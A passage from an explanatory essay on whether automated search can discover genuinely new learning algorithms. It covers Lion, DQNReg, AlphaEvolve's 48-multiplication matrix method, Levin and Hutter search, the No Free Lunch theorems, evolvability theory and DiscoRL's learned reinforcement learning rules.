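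Within the year, a paper by a different group, *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023), provided a theory of the optimiser. It showed that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/decay and 1/decay. If a weight w exceeds 1/decay, then decay × w is greater than 1 and outweighs the sign term whichever way it points, so the weight falls. Chen and colleagues reported that Google had deployed Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search advertisements. Lion passes nearly every test, provided one accepts a modest change to a known mechanism as new. It does less well on independence, because the search began with AdamW and was given gradients that had already been computed.

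*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched for loss functions, the measures of error that training tries to reduce. The agents learn Q, an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action. In DQN, a standard method, the target for Q is Y, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the loss is (Q − Y)². Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered this kind of loss. Starting from DQN, it found a variant called DQNReg:

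loss = (Q − Y)² + 0.1 × Q

The extra term in DQNReg penalises high estimates of reward. Co-Reyes and colleagues noted that this resembles recent methods for preventing agents from overestimating rewards. DQNReg also did well on Atari video games, although the search that found it had used only small, simple tasks.

Some algebra makes it look less new. Completing the square gives

(Q − Y)² + 0.1Q = (Q − (Y − 0.05))² + 0.1Y − 0.0025

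DQN holds Y fixed while it adjusts Q, so the last two terms have no effect on learning. DQNReg is therefore equivalent to ordinary DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward, even though its loss function looks new. If Q is 2 and Y is 1.5, for example, both losses have a slope of 1.1 with respect to Q. Designers of reinforcement learning tasks have long penalized agents slightly for each step, usually to make them finish sooner. The search result is still useful because it shows that such a penalty helps across a range of tasks.

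### The dispute over 48 multiplications

Novelty should be easier to establish in mathematics, where many problems have a published record to beat. Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs with language models, on more than 50 open problems. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. Even so, its most famous result, a way of multiplying matrices, led to a dispute over prior art.

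Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the technical paper, described a procedure with 48 for complex numbers, and called their system "the first method" to find one. But a 48-multiplication method had existed since the 1960s. cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) had even drawn attention to it three years earlier, describing it as a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd. It depends on an identity:

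a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each of the 16 entries of the product matrix is a sum of four products, so it needs two multiplications of the form (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), or 32 in all. The extra terms a₁a₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix, and the extra terms b₁b₂ only on a column of the second. Each kind takes eight multiplications, and the program can reuse the results, so the total is 48. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a 1970 method by Abraham Waksman needs only 46 if division by 2 is possible.

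These older methods do not settle the matter, because the identity holds only if b₂a₂ = a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. Strassen's method doesn't need this condition, so one can cut a large matrix into 16 blocks, treat the blocks as numbers, and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds take 49⁵ multiplications, about 282 million. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 in each round reduces the total to about 255 million, or 10 per cent fewer. In a footnote, Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but explained that they cannot be applied recursively in this way.

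A 2024 paper by Igor Kaporin is a more serious challenge to the claim. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that Kaporin had already announced a similar result. His method also uses 48 multiplications and complex numbers, and it does not need the entries to commute. On this evidence, AlphaEvolve was not the first to find a method with 48 multiplications.

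Mathematicians have exact tools for checking whether two matrix multiplication algorithms are the same. Since AB = (AV)(V⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix V, anyone can disguise a known algorithm by inserting such matrices and rearranging the result. Dumas and colleagues give a disguised version of Strassen's method that appears to need the square root of −1. Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that every method for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications is Strassen's in disguise.

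Some properties are shared by all equivalent versions of an algorithm, so a difference in one of them proves that two algorithms are not equivalent. Dumas and colleagues found an equivalent version of AlphaEvolve's method that uses only rational numbers. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, developed a general test: if an algorithm has an equivalent version in simpler numbers, a certain set of equations must have a solution. The equations have a solution for AlphaEvolve's method but not for Kaporin's, even if all real numbers are allowed. Kaporin's method therefore has no equivalent version in real numbers. If the two methods were equivalent, the rational version of AlphaEvolve's would be one. AlphaEvolve's algorithm is therefore new, although a method with 48 multiplications was already known.

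AlphaEvolve's method uses one fewer multiplication than Strassen's but many more additions (1,264 before any optimisation, against 318, according to the MaplePrimes post), so it is no faster for a single pair of small matrices. Other researchers have still built on the result. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) derived a version whose rounding errors, by one measure, grow more slowly with matrix size than those of any other fast method they knew of.

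AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical optimiser over 15 successive mutations, and the optimiser then found the matrix method. Novikov and colleagues credit the optimiser with "several original ideas". Its visible changes include replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, adding random noise to gradients, and raising and lowering a limit in cycles. These are all familiar in machine learning, so the new mathematics came from a learning procedure made largely of known parts.

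Such a clear answer is rare for learning algorithms. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to rewrite a known algorithm so that it looks new, or a set of properties that stay the same under every such rewrite.

### Do human inventions pass the same tests?

Audits like these can seem unfair, because human inventions also recombine known parts. Adam, for years the standard optimiser in deep learning, combined momentum with the step scaling used in an earlier method, RMSProp. The transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, combined attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, which other researchers had already published. Every algorithm can be broken down into familiar operations such as addition and multiplication. A test that required unfamiliar parts would reject nearly everything people have invented, and a critic with hindsight can usually find some resemblance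 to earlier work.

This is a good argument against dismissing a result just because its parts are known. But a combination is a discovery only if it does something that its parts did not do before. The transformer's designers removed the recurrence that had forced earlier networks to read a text one word at a time, which allowed training to process whole passages in parallel. Lion does something similar on a much smaller scale, since its two averages let it respond quickly to new gradients while retaining the influence of old ones for a long time. In AutoML-Zero's best program, however, each technique does roughly what it already did elsewhere.

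Boden distinguished ideas that combine familiar elements or explore an established way of thinking from ideas that change the way of thinking itself. Lion is a useful product of exploration. None of these searches has yet produced a learning algorithm that changes the established way of thinking, though most human research papers haven't either.

### A working list

Readers can ask six questions about later claims of discovery. The answers to the first three determine whether an algorithm is new, and the other three questions concern its value and who deserves the credit.

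1. After removing idle code and retuning the constants, does it still behave differently from its closest known relative?
2. Can someone state the mechanism, and does it help when inserted into other algorithms?
3. Does a search of earlier work for the mechanism, under any name and in neighbouring fields, come up empty?
4. Does it beat equally well-tuned alternatives on tasks that played no part in the search?
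5. How much did people supply, through the starting program, the primitives or a language model's training data?
6. Do researchers outside the original team use it or build on it?

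## What do the theorems say about searching all programs?

A search can discover a new learning algorithm only if it reaches one in the time available, and a simple count suggests that it never could. AutoML-Zero has 65 primitives. Suppose every instruction names three memory addresses, each with ten possible values. (Ten is illustrative, since the real number varies by experiment and memory type.) One instruction then has 65 × 10³ = 65,000 possible forms. The neural network that evolution rediscovered has 14 instructions, and there are 65,000^14, or about 10^67, programs of that length. At 100 million programs per second, roughly the top speed of AutoML-Zero's 10,000 cores, testing them all would take more than 10^51 years.

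Real and colleagues found the network in a much smaller space. They allowed three primitives in Setup, three in Predict and eight in Learn, with addresses for only four numbers, eight vectors and two matrices. Ignoring the values of constants, these restrictions cut the number of programs with the network's layout from about 10^67 to about 10^38 before the search began.

Both totals also overstate the difficulty, because they count program texts, and many texts express the same algorithm. Idle instructions are by far the largest source of these duplicates. Suppose an algorithm needs four instructions and five of the ten addresses. In a program of 14 instructions, the other ten can be any that write to an address the algorithm doesn't use, which leaves about half of the 65,000 forms for each. There are about 10^45 ways to choose the idle instructions and 1,001 ways to place the working instructions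 among them, so the algorithm appears in the space about 10^48 times. Its share of the space is about one in 10^19, roughly the same as if the search covered only four-instruction programs.

The difficulty of a blind search therefore depends more on the length of the shortest good program and the number of different good programs than on the size of the space. The densities that Real and colleagues measured by random search already include all the duplicates. Duplicates can be useful in an evolutionary search. AutoML-Zero's cache reuses their scores but leaves them in the population, since two programs that behave identically now may behave differently after the next mutation.

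### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way of searching all programs that is, in one precise sense, as fast as any method can be. It applies to problems where a computer can check a proposed answer. For learning algorithms, the check might be whether a program reaches 84 per cent accuracy on a fixed set of tasks. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in rounds:

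1. Write every program as a string of bits, using a code in which no program is the beginning of another.
2. Choose a small time budget, T.
3. Run each program of length l for up to T × 2^−l steps, and check anything it outputs.
4. If no output passes the check, double T and start again.

Each additional bit halves a program's share of the time. With a code of this kind, the shares add up to at most one, so a round never takes more than T steps.

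Suppose a program of l bits produces a correct answer in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first round where T × 2^−l is at least t, which means that T is at least 2^l × t. Because T doubles each round, the budget in that round is less than twice 2^l × t, and all the earlier rounds together take less time than that round. The total time is therefore below 4 × 2^l × t, or about 2^l × t ignoring the factor of 4. The searcher doesn't have to know l, t or anything else about the program in advance.

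The factor 2^l is the same for every instance of a problem. If the best program for factorising numbers has 300 bits, Levin search is 2^300 times slower than that program, whether the number has ten digits or ten thousand. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard Levin search is as fast as the best program. It is also within a constant factor of every other search method, including those nobody has invented yet, because each of them is a program on the list. The same would be true of a human researcher if a program could imitate one, although that program would be extremely long.

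In practice, the constant makes the method useless for all but the shortest programs. The table assumes that running and checking the right program takes a thousandth of a second.

| Length of the shortest good program | Search time on one processor |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | 35 years |
| 60 bits | 37 million years |
| 224 bits | about 10^57 years |

The last row corresponds to the rediscovered network. Choosing one of 65,000 instructions takes about 16 bits, so choosing 14 takes 224 bits, and 2^224 is again about 10^67. Levin himself reportedly acknowledged that a number like 2^500 is finite only in a mathematical sense.

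A constant factor matters less as problem instances grow, because a better growth rate eventually outweighs it. Discovering a learning algorithm is a single problem of fixed size, so the growth rate is irrelevant and the constant accounts for nearly all of the running time. But Levin's result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out faster searches. Evolution, unlike Levin search, makes use of partial success.

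### How a better prior shortens the search

The shares 2^−l are a prior, and the derivation works equally well with any other prior. The search takes about t / P(p) steps, where P(p) is the prior probability of program p. This is the rule used in the first section.

The probabilities can add up to no more than one, so raising some means lowering others. The searcher can keep the possible loss small by spending half the time searching with the new prior and half with the old one. A useless new prior then makes the search at most twice as slow, and a good one still provides at least half of its speed-up.

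−log₂ P(p) can be treated as the program's effective length in bits, so each bit saved halves the search. Suppose a library offered the eight Learn instructions of the rediscovered network as a single instruction. The network would then need seven instructions, and its length would fall from 224 bits to 112. This would make the search 2^112, or about 5 × 10^33, times shorter, but a blind search would still have about 5 × 10^33 programs to try.

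A search can also build such a library itself. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), Schmidhuber described a system that solves a series of tasks and permanently stores every successful program. On each new task, it spends half its time extending the latest successful program and half on programs that start from scratch. New programs can call or copy the stored code. A new program can also make particular instructions more likely in the part of it that the search has yet to write.

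Schmidhuber tested the system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks require more than a billion moves, but a short program that calls itself can generate them all. Without prior training, the system failed to get beyond three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task that also benefits from programs that call themselves, writing n ones followed by n twos. The system solved this task in about eight hours, and within another two or three days it found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

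The final program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, and the other seven solve the puzzle. Schmidhuber calculated that the whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, while the last seven instructions would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14 without the boost. From this, he reported that the earlier task had made the search about 1,000 times faster. He did not complete a search without the earlier task for comparison, which he estimated would have taken several years.

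The experiment also shows how much of a prior can come from people. Schmidhuber chose the easier task and raised the probabilities of some useful instructions by hand. He also calculated that if, with hindsight, he had given the system only the seven instructions the puzzle needs, the solution's probability would have been 1.2 × 10^−6, about 13,000 times higher than with the prior the system had learned. The system cannot devise its own series of easier tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task alone.

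Exhaustive search would soon reach a limit even on an ideal computer. Schmidhuber estimated that a machine with the mass of the Sun, operating at the limits of physics, might find an additional 200-bit program within a minute, but that 300-bit programs would remain out of reach for centuries. He assumed that each program ran for 10^20 steps, far longer than a small training run. Shorter runs would speed up the search, but each additional bit would still double the work.

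Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extended Levin's theory to systems that choose their steps at random from learned probabilities, as language models do. They express the benefit of past experience as

speed-up = 2^I(h:D)

where h is the solution, D is the past data, and I(h:D) is the number of bits by which knowing D shortens the description of h. A hint with ten relevant bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster. In the library example, the library provides 112 bits. The time for each attempt still needs rationing, however. If a search draws programs from its prior and runs each one to the end, a few very slow programs can make the expected time infinite, even if they all eventually stop.

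The formula implies that past work speeds up the search for an algorithm only to the extent that the two share structure. A new combination of known parts may share most of its bits with existing code, so a prior based on that code makes it much easier to find. An algorithm that works on an unfamiliar principle shares fewer bits, so the search must find more of it without help from the prior. The same limit applies to human researchers, whose education is also a prior.

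Achille and Soatto also derive that if the past data and the new solutions come independently from the same process, and a K-bit program could describe that process, then no amount of data can save more than K bits. They argue that human writing has no such limit, because the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text appears to keep growing with their length. That evidence comes from ordinary language, and there are far fewer learning algorithms to learn from. The theory also assumes that each answer can be checked reliably, but a learning algorithm's score is only an estimate from a limited set of tasks.

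### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter found a way to replace Levin's enormous factor with 5. The user provides a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. Three processes then run side by side:

- The first, with 10 per cent of the time, goes through all possible proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that a program does the same as the specification within a certain time limit, it adds the program to a list.
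- The second, also with 10 per cent, calculates these time limits for the input in question.
- The third has the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until one finishes.

For any program p that provably solves the problem within a provable time limit t(x) on input x, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

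where c and d depend on p but not on x. Hutter gives matrix multiplication as an example. If there is a method that takes about n² log n steps for matrices with n rows and columns, and a proof that it works, his algorithm is at most about five times slower on large enough matrices, even though nobody knows the method.

The constant c includes the time needed to find the proof, which doubles with each additional bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, c is more than 10^300 steps. Unlike Levin's factor, c is added only once and doesn't grow with the input, but no computer could ever run that many steps. Mathematicians search among the same proofs, but they don't go through them in order of length.

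The need for a proof also makes the method unsuitable for discovering learning algorithms. Nobody can formally specify "learns well from photographs", and Hutter concedes that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. A goal such as "return the most accurate 14-instruction program on these tasks" can be formally specified, but the algorithm would then search for a provably faster way of finding that program, and there may not be one.

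### No Free Lunch

Levin and Hutter proved that certain searches eventually succeed. The best-known results on what search cannot do are the No Free Lunch theorems. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that all search algorithms perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible cost functions, which assign scores to candidates. Better performance on one class of problems comes with worse performance on another, as they wrote in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). The average gives every cost function equal weight and counts only tests of new candidates.

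A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose there are four programs, and each either passes or fails a test, which makes 16 possible patterns of results. Whichever two programs a search tests first, at least one of them passes in 12 of the 16 patterns. Choosing the second program based on the first result doesn't help, because any remaining program passes in exactly half of the patterns that fit that result. Evolution therefore has no advantage over random search here, since the results of tested programs are unrelated to those of untested ones.

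A similar theorem applies to learning itself. If every way of labelling the data with two labels is equally likely, every learning algorithm is right about unseen examples 50 per cent of the time on average. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain why this has little bearing on real data. Nearly all the datasets in that average are random noise, and at most about one in 6 × 10^29 could be compressed by 100 bits or more. Real data contain patterns and compress easily. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. They could still prove that the networks would do better than chance on new examples.

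Equal weighting is also unrealistic for program search, because it includes scoring functions that cannot exist. Two programs that behave identically must get the same score on a given test, so no scoring function can rate them differently. *Free lunches for function and program induction* (Poli, Graff and McPhee, 2009) proved that free lunches exist when a computer searches for programs or functions with a desired behaviour. *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists* (Poli and Graff, 2009) made a similar case for computer searches for new search algorithms, and for computer scientists who look for them by hand.

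Strauss and Balasubramanian take the theorems much more seriously. *No Free Lunch* describes them as "iron-clad bounds" and suggests that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around them. It is reasonable to ask for that explanation, because anyone who claims that a discovered algorithm is better should be able to name the kind of task on which it is better. AutoML-Zero's tests on other image collections were a step in that direction. But the theorems only rule out an algorithm that is best on every conceivable problem. They leave open whether a search can find one that is better on all the problems people care about, and they apply equally to algorithms invented by people.

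### Powerful predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg studies how simple a powerful learning algorithm can be. He considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives the programs unlimited computing time, memory and data. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

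His main theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more. For any predictor, we can construct a sequence by always writing the opposite of what it predicts, so that it gets every digit wrong. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor and a few additional lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Random guessing doesn't solve the problem, because a similar sequence can keep the predictor's accuracy at about 50 per cent.

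Legg then shows that mathematicians cannot identify the most powerful predictors by proof. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and then output that predictor. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, it would describe the predictor in far fewer than the roughly n bits that its shortest description needs. This is a contradiction, so the proof cannot exist. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible at an n of around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system.

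The theorem on complexity rules out a short, elegant algorithm that learns everything, whether a person or a computer looks for it. The result about proofs hinders human theory more than program search, because a search can test a predictor without proving anything about it. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors would eventually become "mainly an experimental endeavour". But no finite set of tests can confirm that a predictor would learn every sequence in such a large class.

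Legg also found that the difficult sequences matter little in practice. One short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to generate. The short predictor is just as impractical, because after 50 digits it would have to run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, or 5 × 10^30 steps in total, to make a single prediction. Legg's theorems don't establish which algorithms learn realistic data quickly, which is what anyone looking for a better learning algorithm needs to know.

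### What evolution can learn from scores

In 2007 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of what evolution can achieve in a reasonable time. In his model, the target is a function that labels each input +1 or −1. Each generation has a current candidate and a limited number of mutants. The estimated fitness of each is its label times the correct label, averaged over a sample of inputs. If some mutants are clearly better than the current candidate, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that is about equally good does. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to any target in the class from any starting point. The number of generations, mutants and samples may grow only as a fixed power of the number of input variables n, such as n³.

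Rules such as "inputs 1 and 4 are both on" are evolvable when the inputs are random, because evolution can add the right conditions one at a time and fitness shows which changes help. Parity functions, which report whether an odd number of the inputs in some hidden set are on, are not evolvable. If a candidate's set differs from the hidden one by even one input, the two functions agree on exactly half of all cases, so the candidate's fitness is zero, the same as for a completely wrong set. With 50 inputs there are about 10^15 possible sets, and the scores don't distinguish those close to the hidden set from the rest.

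Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes of functions are exactly those learnable with correlational queries. A learner using these queries can ask roughly how well a function of its choice correlates with the target, but never sees individual examples. One direction of the proof is simple, because measuring a mutant's fitness amounts to making such a query. For the other direction, Feldman designed mutations so that the surviving variant's code records the answer to a query. Evolution can therefore carry out any learning procedure that relies on these queries, although the mutations have to be designed for the purpose.

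This limit applies less to human researchers because they can look at individual examples. Each example of a parity function gives one equation about the hidden set, so with 50 inputs and no errors in the data, slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough to identify the set. A researcher who saw only the scores would face the same limit as evolution. Feldman's result rules out efficiently discovering targets from scores alone when partial versions do no better than chance, but it doesn't rule out targets that evolution can reach through measurable improvements.

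The theorem applies to learning algorithms only by analogy. In AutoML-Zero, fitness is a program's accuracy after training, not its correlation with one fixed function, and the program has access to individual examples even though the search does not. Feldman proved that linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold, are not evolvable if evolution has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. Yet evolution in AutoML-Zero soon found programs that learn linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because evolving the right weights for a task is a different problem from evolving a procedure that finds them.

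### Decisive limits or worst cases?

On the stricter reading of these results, program search is unlikely to succeed without human help. Each bit that separates the prior from the target doubles the length of a blind search, and those bits can only come from people, past data or more testing. A small network takes 224 bits when written in simple instructions, and a modern training system would take many more. The primitives, training tasks and libraries that make the search feasible also make it more likely to find something close to what people already know.

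Schmidhuber takes the opposite view of the No Free Lunch theorems, arguing that real problems are closely related and that nearly all of computer science deals with the few unusual problems that have regularities to exploit. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments support him, as does Legg's finding about the sequences that defeat simple predictors. Random scoring functions and sequences that take exponentially long to compute do not resemble the tasks people want machines to learn, so these two sets of theorems do not limit what program search can find in practice.

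The number of programs a blind search must test is a more serious obstacle because it affects ordinary tasks as well. But AutoML-Zero shows that evolution can succeed with far fewer tests. Even if 10^18 of the 10^38 programs in the restricted space were as good as the rediscovered network, which is a generous allowance for duplicates, a blind search would still need about 10^20 attempts to find one. At AutoML-Zero's top speed, the experiment's 1,000 processes could have tested at most about 4 × 10^12 programs in five days. Using the scores of partial solutions therefore made the search at least ten million times shorter.

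That saving was possible because incomplete versions of the network predicted better than chance. Incomplete versions of a parity function do not, and no theorem settles whether incomplete versions of undiscovered learning algorithms would do better than chance.

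## Would more compute be enough?

Program space is enormous, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and some prominent researchers expect that to be enough. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build their own knowledge into a system because this helps straight away. But far more computation becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and general methods overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton therefore wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

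Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, applies a similar idea to the whole of AI. An AI-generating algorithm would learn how to produce general AI, so people would not have to build it piece by piece. It would need to discover network architectures, learning algorithms and suitable environments to learn in. The precedent is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. Clune thought either this approach or the manual one could succeed first.

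Based on their DiscoRL results, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) suggest that the design of reinforcement learning algorithms may in future be "led by automated methods that can scale effectively with data and compute".

Evolution is good evidence that an undirected process can produce an excellent learner, but it took billions of years and an unknown amount of "computation". Sutton argues for methods that keep improving as computation grows. Program search may or may not be one of them, depending on how easily it can get from poor programs to good ones.

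### Why selection can beat counting

Suppose a good algorithm differs from the starting program by four changes, and a random mutation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the next one. A blind search has to make all four in the same attempt, which takes about 10^16 attempts. A search that keeps each improvement needs about 10,000 attempts per change, or 40,000 in total. At AutoML-Zero's top speed, the blind search would take about three years and the selective one less than a thousandth of a second.

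This works only if every change raises the score by itself. If some changes help only in combination, the search has to find them together.

| Changes that help only in combination | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10^4 |
| Two of the four | about 10^8 |
| Three of the four | about 10^12 |
| All four | 10^16 |

The largest such group accounts for nearly all of the compute the search needs, and each additional member multiplies that amount by 10,000. If the compute a fixed budget buys doubled every two years, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 27 years. Extra compute therefore helps a lot when the gaps between improvements are narrow but is nearly useless when they are wide.

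A program sometimes survives for a while by luck with a change that doesn't affect its score. If one program in 100 already has the first of two necessary changes, finding the second takes about 10^6 attempts instead of 10^8. But the scores don't distinguish the first change from thousands of others that will never be useful, so the programs that have it may well disappear before the search finds the second.

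Some gains also lead in the wrong direction, a problem known as deception. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated it in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze. In their harder maze, heading towards the exit led into a dead end, and the correct route began by moving away from the exit. When they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, evolution solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs. It succeeded in 39 of 40 runs when they instead rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. Much of any extra computing power spent on rewarding closeness to the exit would have gone into refining robots that ended up in the dead end.

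Rewarding novelty also has limits. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, rewarding novelty rarely succeeded either. Program space is similarly unbounded, and it contains endless programs that are new but useless.

In AutoML-Zero, writing a single teacher's weights into the program was also a deceptive shortcut. Real and colleagues removed it by adding more teachers rather than more compute.

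### Training an update rule with gradients

The strongest evidence for scale comes from learned update rules, which researchers improve by following a slope instead of testing random changes. This slope, called a meta-gradient, is calculated by working back through an update that the rule made. In the taxi example, w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. After one trip of 1 km with a fare of £2, w becomes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. On a test trip of 2 km, where the right fare is £4, half the squared error is 8 × (1 − rate)². Its slope with respect to the rate is −16 × (1 − rate), or −14.4. A higher rate would reduce the error, so a small step against the slope, with a multiplier of 0.01, raises the rate to 0.244. A new learner with this rate would reach w = 0.488 after the same first trip, which is closer to the correct value of 2.

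Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used this method to train a whole network as an update rule. For each situation, their agents produced a set of action probabilities and 30 further numbers with no assigned meaning. The rule read a stretch of an agent's experience backwards. For each step, it calculated how to change the probability of the chosen action and what the 30 numbers should have been. It received the rewards but not the observations, so the same rule could train agents in very different environments. Training went as follows:

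1. Many agents with random weights each started in an environment of their own.
2. Every 20 time steps, each agent updated itself with the shared rule.
3. After several updates, the computer measured how well the agents were doing and worked back through the updates to find how each weight in the rule had affected the result.
4. It averaged these meta-gradients over all the agents, adjusted the rule and continued, replacing agents that had reached the end of their lifetimes.

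Computer memory limited step 3 to a short window of updates, so the method gave little direct credit for benefits that appeared much later.

The training environments were 15 toy problems, mostly small grids with objects to collect. On most of them, the resulting rule beat A2C, a standard algorithm designed by people. The rule was then used to train new agents on Atari video games, which were not among its training environments. These agents outperformed humans on 14 games, though the rule was still behind A2C on Atari overall. The number of games on which agents outperformed humans rose quickly as Oh and colleagues trained the rule on more toy environments. Tasks in which the first action determined a much later reward helped especially.

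The 30 numbers are a real example of changes that help only in combination. They could not affect an agent's choices until the rule both gave them useful content and used it. Training was very unstable without several stabilising terms. When Oh and colleagues replaced the 30 numbers with a ready-made value function (an estimate of future reward), training was stable but produced a worse rule. Gradients may have made this combination easier to find because they can strengthen both parts slightly at the same time, whereas a program either contains an instruction or does not.

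### DiscoRL

In DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues applied the same approach on a much larger scale. They trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, on those games plus ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. The table uses figures from *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the team's article in *Nature*. Neither rule was trained on the table's last three benchmarks.

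| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 57 | 103 |
| Agents in parallel | 128 | 206 |
| Specialised processor cores | 1,024 for 64 hours | 2,048 for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | Similar |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | Higher score than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a puzzle game | Lower score than Disco103 | Close to the best known algorithm |

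The Atari figure is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. It was higher than any earlier published rule's score. Disco57 also beat the published methods on ProcGen, which had not been used to discover it. These results are much stronger than any recorded for program search, where the evolved classifier in AutoML-Zero beat only weak baselines.

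The effect of compute alone is harder to determine. Disco103 used nearly twice as many core-hours as Disco57, but also nearly twice as many environments, and more varied ones. According to the project page, performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. *AI that develops its own algorithms* (Lehman, 2025), a commentary on the work, also notes that performance scaled with the number of distinct environments. People designed those environments, so if progress is limited by a shortage of varied environments, more processors will not be enough.

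A computer might be able to generate the environments too, as Clune proposed. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested this with little compute by repeating DiscoRL's procedure with 16 games made from random neural networks. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with an untrained one on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people, but the standard DQN algorithm did better than the new rule on nearly all of them. Gaspard's training used 225 million steps, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best result, so it is still unclear whether generated games would be enough at full scale.

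Gaspard also compared Disco103 with DQN on the six games designed by people. The figures are average scores for five agents, and higher is better.

| Game | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

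Disco103 was ahead on two games and behind on four. These agents were small, trained for 4 million steps, and received the Atari games as 128 bytes of memory instead of images. DiscoRL's published Atari results came from large networks and far longer training. DiscoRL's advantage evidently does not extend to every setting, and a small project might be better off with DQN.

### Are DiscoRL's predictions new?

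DiscoRL's agents also make predictions with no assigned meaning, and the team reports that these capture "novel semantics". The predictions often jump shortly before a large reward. They contain information about future policy entropy (how random the agent's choices will be), and they draw on parts of the image that the policy and the value estimate do not. Changing the later predictions strongly affects the targets for earlier ones.

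Most of these properties have precedents. Learning a prediction from later predictions is called bootstrapping, and it has been central to reinforcement learning since the 1980s. Maximum-entropy methods, such as soft actor-critic from 2018, already include future entropy in their estimates of value. The 30 numbers in the 2020 system were also close to a known idea, since a small network could recover the ordinary value function from them. However, they also contained values for shorter time horizons, which a single standard estimate does not provide.

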